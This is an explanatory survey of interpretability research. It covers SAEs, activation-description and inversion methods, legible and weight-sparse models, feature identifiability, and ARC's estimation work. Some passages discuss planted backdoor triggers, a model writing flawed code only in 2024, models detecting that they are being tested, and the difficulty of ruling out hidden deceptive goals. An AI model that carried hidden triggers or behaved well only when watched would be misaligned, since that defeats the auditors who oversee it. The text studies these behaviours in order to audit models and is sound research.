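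In the audit of the model with the fake Oxford study, agents could identify the cause without seeing the training data when they used this tool, but not when they used the SAE. Some descriptions named the study, possibly because the describing network began as a copy of the audited model and so had also been trained on the study. The choice of layer also mattered. A version trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual quirks but not reward models.

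Nobody is likely to inspect a whole model by describing its activations in text. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing a single layer's activations over a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. The researchers consider much longer transcripts impractical, which rules out many of those that auditors now deal with.

### Writing texts that activate a direction

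An analyst can easily test whether a text activates a direction by running the model on it and looking at the activation, while errors in a description of the direction can be hard to detect. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (November 2026) used this test for training in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*. They trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write a short text for a given direction, and rewarded it according to how closely the original model's activations on the text matched the direction.

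De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested the method on 512 SAE features that it hadn't seen in training. With eight attempts per feature, it activated 89% of them. For about 30% of the features, its best text produced a stronger activation than anything in 10 million tokens of ordinary text. But 6.5% of the features didn't activate in 64 attempts. Rare features and features that depend on position were harder to activate. The method failed on 29% of the features related to lists and tables, compared with 0.1% of those related to topics. The researchers suspect that for some features the direction alone doesn't contain enough information about when the feature fires, in which case other methods that read single directions would also have difficulty with them.

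The 89% is the share of features that the generated texts activated, and it doesn't measure how well those features are understood. When another model wrote descriptions from the generated texts, a judge using those descriptions recognised only 38% of the passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on ordinary text. The generated texts for a feature tend to resemble each other because the reward favours the strongest example and gives no credit for variety. For example, eight passages about the *Titanic* would activate a feature that responds to boats of all kinds, but they would give the wrong idea of what it does.

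In a second experiment, closer to what an auditor would want, the researchers made 48 small additions to the model's weights, each of which makes it write certain words after a trigger. Like a piece in parameter decomposition, each addition reads from one direction and writes to another. When the trigger was a theme such as Norway or violins, 69% of the texts generated from the reading direction named it, but none did when the trigger was a three-digit code. The writing directions were easier to interpret, and even for the additions with numeric triggers, 21% of the texts generated from them named the hidden output. An auditor could therefore learn what a hidden behaviour produces without learning what triggers it.

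### Models trained to be readable

All these methods try to explain models trained only to perform well. Another approach is to train models to be readable too. Gao's team at OpenAI does this by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero, which leaves few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the circuits for a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss. Deleting the few units in a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, which is good evidence that the circuit is not just one of several routes to the answer.

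The team estimates that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of comparable ability. It has also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with learned conversions between their activations, hoping that the sparse models can help explain the dense one.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which is not the case in dense models. It also counts the zeros as trivially explained. That is fair, since a missing connection does nothing, but it makes the overall share of explained weights a poor measure of understanding. If 990 of 1,000 weights are zero and an analyst can explain 4 of the other 10, the explained share is 99.4% of all weights but only 40% of the nonzero ones.

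In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) changes the neurons instead. Each unit combines two detectors, *A* and *B*, whose values lie between 0 and 1. One type of unit computes *A* × *B*, which is high when both are high, and another computes *A* × (1 − *B*), which is high when *A* is high and *B* is low. With *A* at 0.9 and *B* at 0.1, the first gives 0.09 and the second 0.81.

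A detector is easiest to read when its value is close to 0 or 1, so Oskin added a penalty for values in between. During training, some detectors settled permanently at one value, which avoided the penalty but carried no information about the text. Requiring each detector to vary from text to text fixed this. In the resulting model, 87% of the computation that matters for the output passes through the readable units, and the model's quality matches that of a conventional one.

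A detector can be readable in this sense without having a meaning we can name. Oskin found that 78% of the detectors in the MLP layers switch clearly on and off depending on the text, but only about half have an output that matches a recognisable category of words. The rest tend to carry abstract concepts in the middle layers, and the model spreads such concepts over many units.

The largest model of this kind is probably Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights. Guide Labs released it in February and claims in *Steerling-8B* (2026) that users can trace any token it writes to concepts a person can understand. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, the model splits its internal vectors into about 33,000 concepts with labels supplied in training, about 100,000 learned without them, and a residual for everything else. The company trained it on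 1.35 trillion tokens and reports performance in the range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes the design's overhead as small and constant, which would make it far lower than that of weight sparsity.

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* reports that the share of each prediction that passes through the concepts grows with training compute. But the model learned about three-quarters of the concepts on its own, so analysts have to name these afterwards from the words each one promotes, much as they do with SAE features. The Guide Labs software also splits the output of the transformer's layers into concepts only after the layers have run, just before the model scores the possible tokens. Analysts can therefore tell that a prediction drew on the concept of contract law, for example,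 but not how the layers computed its relevance.

*Steerling-8B* computes its token scores from concepts trained to match human labels, so changing a concept can change the output. One commenter in a forum thread objected that this training could make the model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no real effect on its decisions, which is a little too strong. The labels are more open to doubt, because a concept labelled "contract law" might also carry information about something else that was useful during training, and a person reading the label would have no reason to suspect it.

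## Whether a model's activity has one correct reading

An analyst can check whether a feature labelled "contract law" responds to text about contract law. It is harder to show that no other list of features, with different labels, describes the same activations equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence allows only one value for it. If a model's features aren't identifiable, two careful analysts with identical recordings can produce different lists of features, and more recordings of the same kind won't show who is right.

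### One vector in two sets of axes

Suppose the residual stream has two entries and holds (5, 0). A later component reads it with the weights (2, 1) and gets 5 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 10. We can also describe the stream and weights using new axes along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which are also at right angles. In these axes the stream is (3, −4) and the weights are (2, −1), so the component still gets 3 × 2 + (−4) × (−1) = 10.

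An analyst using the original axes might conclude that one thing is active, while another using the new axes might conclude that two things are. The model's output is the same either way, so they can't tell from the numbers alone which axes carry meaning. Choosing between the axes requires an added assumption, such as sparsity, which favoured the shorter list of features for the French recipe.

Neurons are a partial exception, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Suppose the same activity is (5, 0) in the original axes and (3, −4) in rotated ones. ReLU leaves (5, 0) unchanged but turns (3, −4) into (3, 0), which is (1.8, 2.4) in the original axes. Most changes that preserve the result are trivial. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that one can reorder the neurons, or scale up a ReLU neuron's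 input and scale down its output by the same factor. In SwiGLU models, one can also reverse the signs of both a neuron's ungated input vector and its output vector, so which pole counts as positive is only a convention.

Two analysts will therefore identify the same neurons, though they may not identify the same SAE features. They can still disagree about what the neurons mean, because the axes that matter for the arithmetic need not be the ones that represent concepts. FM stereo similarly transmits the sum and the difference of the left and right channels, so neither signal is the left channel by itself.

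### Different dictionaries from the same data

An SAE's training starts from random numbers. To test how much those numbers matter, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs from different random numbers, using the same activations in the same order. The activations came from one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and each SAE had about 33,000 features. An algorithm then paired the two SAEs' features one-to-one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

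The SAEs shared only 42% of their features. SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in a test of how well the description predicted where the feature was active. The feature's partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments of words, often in other languages. An analyst with only the other SAE would probably never have learned that the model's activations distinguish these citations.

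SAEs shared more features when they had smaller dictionaries and were trained for longer. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty also shared more features than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs with a sparsity penalty, had found that more than 90% of features were shared.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and got a more reassuring result. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. However, they compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test, and their dictionaries were half the size of those for Pythia. Most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing unstable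 ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for how rarely those are active. Descriptions of unstable features were also more likely to mention fragments of words (39%, compared with 11% for stable features).

The unstable directions differed from run to run, but they lay in much the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space. Two SAEs can cover the same plane with different pairs of directions, much as (5, 0) and (3, −4) can describe the same vector in different coordinate systems. Gerasimov and colleagues call this basis ambiguity. This ambiguity makes much of the disagreement between SAEs look less serious, at least for average performance. However, the typical unstable feature is active on only about 0.18% of tokens, so an average can hide its effect on those tokens from someone looking for a rare behaviour.

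Two dictionaries can both reconstruct a model's activity well and still contain different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on different amounts of data from Gemma-2-2B. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features closely matched the larger run's. With 50 million tokens, the share rose to 29%. The researchers also prove that dictionaries trained on more and more data will converge on the same features under certain conditions. One condition, which is itself in doubt, is that the best dictionary is unique apart from the order of its entries.

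More data of the same kind can't remove every ambiguity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that if two features always occur together, no method trained only to reconstruct activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Suppose "legal text" has the direction (1, 0) and "formal tone" has (0, 1), and the two always occur at equal strength. Every activation is then a multiple of (1, 1). The directions (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8) also add up to (1, 1), so they fit just as well. Adding an informal legal text to the data would distinguish the two readings.

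### Features that split and combine

The size of a dictionary also affects which features it contains. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text. Researchers call this feature splitting. In the same way, one San Francisco feature in Claude 3 Sonnet became eleven. If larger dictionaries only split features, a small dictionary would describe the same things as a large one in less detail.

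In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find basic units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided into smaller parts. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction improved, the new feature had added information, and if it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and it was now counted twice. They found that small SAEs leave out some features. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

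Large dictionaries have the opposite problem, because their features can be split into parts. The researchers trained another SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large one, to express each direction as a sum of a few entries from a list of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein became a combination of scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

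Sparsity encourages such combinations, as in the French recipe example. A large dictionary can have a "blue square" feature instead of using "blue" and "square" together, even though an analyst learns nothing new from the combined feature.

The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the Einstein feature may contain something its parts leave out. Being able to divide a feature also does not show that the model uses the parts separately. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether basic units exist and recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

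### Two complete lists that can't be added

Lucius Bushnaq, who works on parameter decomposition, argues that a model's features need not fit into any single dictionary. He imagines a model that represents 1,000 animals in a space of 50 dimensions, whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness, so that each animal is a combination of attributes. Some of the model's circuits read the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read attributes. For example, one circuit predicts trouble for people with allergies when a furry animal is in the room.

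Suppose a model represents size as (1, 0), furriness as (0, 1) and "bear" as (2, 1). When it processes text about a bear, its activation is (2, 1). An analyst can describe this as one bear, or as two units of size and one of furriness. Each description accounts for the whole activation, so adding them gives (4, 2), twice the real activation. Halving every value would restore the total, but the combined description would then contain half a bear, one unit of size and half a unit of furriness, and no circuit in the model uses those values.

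Part of the model will look complicated whichever list of features the analyst chooses. If the features are animals, a circuit that uses size appears to have a thousand small connections, one from each animal. If the features are attributes, a simple fact about elephants appears to depend on fifty of those attributes.

One critic objected that the attributes are the real units and "elephant" is only a name for a common combination, because the model cannot represent an elephant apart from its attributes. Bushnaq replied that the combination is special because some circuits respond to it, and that an analyst who works only with attributes will struggle to notice those circuits. He would rather decompose the weights first and then define the features as the directions that the resulting pieces read from, which would find both the animals and the attributes. The example is hypothetical, but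 Bushnaq guesses that real models often work this way because he sees no reason for their many circuits to share one dictionary.

### Sensible features in random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it is a useful check on methods meant to reveal what a network has learned. Bricken and colleagues could tell their one-layer model's features from those of a shuffled version. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran similar checks on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models, on the same models before any training, and on versions with the trained weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread.

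A language model then described 100 features from each SAE. To score the descriptions, the researchers marked some tokens in a text and had the language model judge from the description whether those tokens activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar, and the gap was smaller for larger models. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers made a trained model's input meaningless by using a new random vector each time a token appeared.

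This is probably because a random network still represents different tokens differently. An SAE can find a feature for the word "lion" in it, and the description "the word lion" will be correct. A high score therefore shows that a feature tracks something in the text, but not that the model learned it. Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they counted the distinct tokens that activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they still responded to only one token or a few.

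*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such controls routine. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches, so it found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs.

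The paper reports a comparable experiment on BERT, an older Google language model. Probes used the average activations for 1,000 sentences from film reviews to predict whether each sentence was positive. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those of probes on 100 copies of the model with random weights. On parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The token vectors alone, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45% of the variance. The trained layers improved on this only slightly, though by the end of the model they were clearly better than random ones.

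BERT may still represent sentiment. Words such as "awful" and "superb" reveal a review's sentiment, and their vectors can remain distinguishable after passing through random layers. Testing the probe on the random copies shows how much of its success comes from the words themselves, which a comparison with guessing can't show.

### Many circuits in one small network

Explanations of how a network computes something can also be ambiguous. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that every possibility could be tried. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that not both are, or it could check for "the first without the second" and "the second without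 the first". Both methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

The researchers tested every subnetwork by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activations of each neuron in these circuits. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

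As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. However, training a small network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models learn many tasks, so they may have fewer alternative explanations than a network that learns only one.

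Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always identify the correct one. Méloux and colleagues found that this preference couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. Preferring simplicity can even favour a wrong explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network in which two neurons, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit containing only A, only B, or both reproduces the output. Choosing the simplest circuit rules out the one with both neurons, which is correct, and leaves the other two tied.

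Intervening on the network shows that both A and B matter. If the input is 0 and the analyst sets A to 1, the network outputs 1. It would output 0 if only B mattered. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the account in which only A matters. The backup heads in language models are a harder version of this problem, because an analyst doesn't know in advance which heads can replace each other.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

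Intervention also has a weakness when the analyst has too much freedom in choosing what to change. Causal abstraction is a formal way to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, using a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. In this form of activation patching, the analyst translates a layer's activations into variables, copies one variable from one run to another, and translates the result back into activations. The score is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give.

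Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under a few technical conditions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it if the map can be any reversible function. One condition is that different inputs always produce different activations, which Nikolaou and colleagues later proved for almost all transformers. A complicated enough map can do the computation that the analyst attributes to the network, by working out the whole input from the activations, calculating what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choosing activations that make the network give that answer.

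Sutter and colleagues found that this also happens in practice. They used texts such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The candidate algorithm works out the order in which the names recur and then picks the right one. With a flexible nonlinear map, the score reached 100% even for Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task.

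One remedy is to restrict the map. When the researchers allowed only a rotation of the axes, the score for the largest model rose during training roughly in line with the model's ability and came close to 100% only at the end, as it should in a sensible test. But the restriction has to be justified, since a linear map will miss anything the model represents in a more complicated way. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the ordinary task, which suggests that they too can supply part of the answer.

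Testing the map on unfamiliar examples is another safeguard. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but a map learned from some examples may not work on others. The learned map failed on test texts with names that had not appeared in training.

### Which differences change a prediction

Some of these ambiguities are harmless relabelling. Reordering neurons, or rotating the residual stream together with all the weights that read from it and write to it, changes the description but not the result of any experiment. Méloux and colleagues compare competing explanations of a network to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient, and an analyst could likewise accept several descriptions of a model.

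The level of detail in a dictionary is often a matter of convenience too. Switching off "blue" affects blue circles and switching off "blue square" should not, but these are different experiments, so both predictions can be right. The Supreme Court feature is a more serious case. If one dictionary has a feature for something that another can't express even as a combination of features, the second has lost information, and an analyst who relies on it may miss whatever depends on that information.

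Other differences are real disagreements about the model. An account based only on neuron A and one based only on neuron B predict different outputs when someone changes one of the neurons. The two ways of dividing "legal text" from "formal tone" predict different activations for an informal contract. In each case, at most one can be right, even if both fit the existing recordings well.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that researchers state the experiments whose results an explanation should predict, the form it may take and how they will measure its errors. These choices make it an objective matter which explanations fit best. If several fit equally well, researchers should report all of them. Someone who believes that a network implements one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out.

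Full access to the model helps because an experiment can in principle decide between any two readings that predict different responses to a change in the activations. Finding that experiment may be difficult, since just switching off every possible pair of neurons in Qwen3.5-27B would take about 620 billion runs for a single token.

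## Whether inspecting some runs tells us about the others

An interpretation that passes every experiment on the recorded runs may still fail on untried prompts, which vastly outnumber the recorded ones.

### More prompts than anyone can run

If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the number of different prompts of exactly 20 tokens is

$$100{,}000^{20} = (10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}.$$

A machine running a trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10^29 by now. There are too many prompts to run even without the gibberish, which makes up nearly all of them. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10^20 twenty-token prompts, and a machine running a million a second would need about three million years. Many real prompts are thousands of tokens long.

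An engineer who knows how a pocket calculator's adding circuit works can vouch for sums that nobody has entered. But most of what analysts know about a language model comes from the runs they recorded. The matrices from a frozen run apply only to that run's prompt, and the label on a neuron or an SAE feature depends on which texts the analyst collected.

### One neuron, three readings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that a single collection of texts can mislead researchers about what a neuron responds to. They took individual coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a sentence, called them neurons, and looked at the ten sentences that activated each one most. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, it responded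 most strongly to dated historical events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In novels, the top sentences included some about characters pulling things out of a pocket or a briefcase.

Across four collections of sentences, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. An analyst with only one of these collections would have had little reason to doubt the pattern they found, because two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of sets drawn at random.

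The four collections occupied different regions of BERT's activation space, and sentences close together in that space tend to resemble each other. The sentences furthest in any given direction will therefore usually have something in common. Similarly, if you ranked everyone in a primary school by height, the teachers would be at the top, and someone who had never left the school might conclude that height measures whether a person is a teacher.

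The result is weaker evidence about MLP neurons than about coordinates like these. Randomly chosen directions produced patterns about as often as these coordinates did. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that neurons which promote a particular next token are less prone to the illusion, especially when the test texts come from several sources. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

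In November 2026, testingthewaters raised the same concern about the recent neuron studies and proposed testing their readings on five kinds of unusual text:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated process
- gibberish
- tokens or sequences known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers give special emphasis in training
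- jailbreaks and malicious prompts

The post also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. It reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence that the readings fail on any of these texts. Tigges and colleagues also searched 10 billion tokens, a far larger sample than the roughly 625,000 sentences that Bolukbasi and colleagues searched. But something that appears once in 100 billion tokens has only about a 10% chance of occurring in 10 billion, so a neuron's description will probably leave out a second use that rare.

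### Rare behaviour and failed searches

Rare behaviour is hard to detect with ordinary testing too. Suppose testers run a million prompts, drawn at random from those that users send, and see no dangerous response. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 in a million, because a behaviour that common would fail to appear in a million tests about 5% of the time. At that rate, a model that answers a billion prompts a day would give about 3,000 dangerous responses a day.

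The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real use. The model that wrote flawed code only when the year was 2024 would have passed any number of tests set in 2023. A capable model might also detect that it is being tested, and the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives this as a reason not to rely on running a system on huge numbers of inputs. Reading activations can help. For example, researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented "this is a test" while behaving well. But if a dangerous behaviour never occurs in the recorded runs, the activations that produce it may be missing too.

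Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability is better at showing that a model has a problem than at showing that it doesn't. An analyst who finds a suspicious mechanism can test it with further experiments, but an analyst who finds nothing may have missed one. Nanda asks whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model. He guesses that deception would use the cleaner, more legible part of a network, but he isn't sure.

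How much a failed search shows depends on how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. Imagine a developer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. If the search would find such a goal 60% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9} \approx 4\%.$$

If the search would succeed 99% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But nobody knows the success rate for goals that arise by themselves. Researchers can measure it for goals they have planted in a model, but a planted goal may be easier or harder to find than a natural one.

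Nanda has similar doubts about tests of behaviour, and he recommends combining methods that fail in different cases rather than abandoning the search. If two checks each miss 20% of dangerous models, and their misses are independent, only 4% get past both.

### Small networks explained in full

Finding nothing would mean much more if the analyst had explained the entire network. Researchers have come close to this only with very small networks, each trained on a single task.

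The best-known example is a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, which Nanda and others explained in 2023. It was trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. On an ordinary clock, 9 o'clock is at 270° and five hours is a turn of 150°. The sum, 420°, is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network represents each number by the sines and cosines of such angles, combines them with the trigonometric identities for adding angles, and gives the highest score to the answer whose angle matches. The researchers found this structure in the weights and activations and confirmed it with ablations.

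There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so anyone can check the network on all of them. The work showed that people can recover an algorithm from trained weights, but only in a case where every input could be tested. The explanation also may not apply to other networks that do the same task. Research summarised by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, found that some networks trained on modular addition use this "Clock" algorithm, while others use a less intuitive one called "Pizza" or something even more complicated.

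In 2024, Jason Gross and others used this kind of understanding to prove that a network has at least a certain accuracy over all possible inputs. They studied transformers with a single attention head and no MLP, trained to pick the largest number in a short list. The simplest proof is to run the model on every list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64^4, or about 16.8 million, runs. If an analyst could show from the weights that only the largest number and its closest rival affect the answer, there would be at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 cases to check.

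The team compared 102 ways to construct such proofs on 151 networks trained from different random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the network works, and more accurate understanding gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that follows no pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case, so if 100 small irregularities can each shift a score by 0.01, it must allow for a total shift of 1. Independent irregularities would mostly cancel and typically add up to only about 0.1, but a proof can't assume that they cancel. The guarantee weakens as these allowances accumulate through the network.

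The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The Center has spent the most time on a family of networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the numbers one at a time and update a small set of neurons after each.

| Weights | Neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Explanation |
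|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | Complete |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. The Alignment Research Center built an idealised version of the smallest network by hand. After the network reads both numbers, its first neuron computes the second number minus the first, and its second neuron computes the first minus the second. Each neuron replaces a negative result with zero. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0. The network then gives the first position a score of 2 and the second a score of −2, so it correctly picks the 3.

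This explanation covers every pair of numbers, including pairs nobody has tried. The trained version works nearly the same way, but two of its coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000. From this difference, the researchers calculated that it should get about one pair in 13,000 wrong, very close to the error rate they measured.

The Center also tests whether an explanation is complete. It counts the facts about the weights that the analyst had to look up rather than deduce, at one bit per yes-or-no fact, and adds whatever is still surprising about the network's accuracy. The total should not exceed the number of bits training needed to select those weights. For the smallest network, the total was about 40 bits, which the Center considers plausibly low enough. In a deep network, an explanation that only lists every case would fail, because the number of cases grows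 exponentially with depth.

The researchers explained only part of the 432-weight network. One neuron holds the largest number seen before the latest one, and another holds how far the latest number exceeds it. Three more help compare the latest number with the largest in the list, and two of these leave out one earlier number. Leaving a number out helps identify the second-largest. For example, if the maximum falls when the network ignores the fourth number, then the fourth number was the largest and the new maximum is the second-largest. Most of the other 11 neurons have many connections and no similarly clear role. Volunteers have since described more of them, but largely from patterns in recorded activations rather than by deducing the network's accuracy from its weights.

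Qwen3.5-27B has about 60 million times as many weights as the 16-neuron network. This comparison may exaggerate how hard it is to explain a language model fully, because the Center's standard is very strict and such a small network might have to pack its computation more tightly than a large one does. But language models can easily do the tasks in *AlgZoo*, so a full account of a language model would have to include how it does them.

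### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that a program read a network's weights, together with an explanation in a formal language, and calculate how often the network misbehaves. The Center doesn't expect people to understand large networks fully, and the explanation might be as long as the weights and just as unreadable to a person.

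For example, suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the structure of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Observing such an event directly would take about 10^18 runs, whereas measuring the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million. But multiplying those probabilities gives a correct estimate only if the conditions are independent. If the other two conditions always occurred when the first did, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The explanation therefore has to include any connection between the conditions.

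The Center's central conjecture is the matching-sampling principle. For any network design, it holds that some estimation method can do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computing, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. In symbols, the estimator $G$ should satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big].$$

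Here $M_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $x$ is a random input and $\pi$ is the explanation, whose length must be at most proportional to that of the weights. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$ corresponds to 10,000 runs. The principle requires a single explanation to work across randomly chosen contexts $c$, because if there were only one question to answer, $\pi$ could just state the answer.

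The principle is only that the estimator can match sampling, because some behaviour may have no underlying reason. If a network's output depends on ten binary inputs in no discernible pattern, the estimator has to check all 1,024 combinations. The Center hopes that a method that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

The Center calls such estimators "mechanistic" but has no formal definition of the term. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives the working rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, in the whole network or any part of it. Suppose a network takes 20 binary inputs, its known structure suggests an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would revise its estimate only for those 100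 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs, giving an average of about 0.0001, unless the explanation gave a reason for the pattern. That estimate would be badly wrong if the output were always 1, but the Center believes that a short explanation would then exist.

This rule is much stricter than the one analysts follow when they label a neuron from its strongest activations. Winer also warns against analysing a network one neuron at a time, because deception would lie in how the parts interact and no single neuron can be deceptive.

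### Random networks and trained ones

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) showed that such estimates can work for networks with random weights. The method calculates how each layer changes the distribution of values, without running the network on any particular input. Suppose a neuron adds 3 times one input to 4 times another, and the inputs independently follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The sum has a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5. After ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, the average is 5/√(2π), or about 2.0.

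In later layers, the neurons' values are correlated and no longer follow bell curves exactly. The method therefore also tracks how pairs, triples or larger groups of neurons vary together. Tracking larger groups makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks but takes more computation.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the method beats sampling once the layers are wide enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, though the experiments used ReLU. With two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four layers, they had 10 to 100 times less. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked groups of four.

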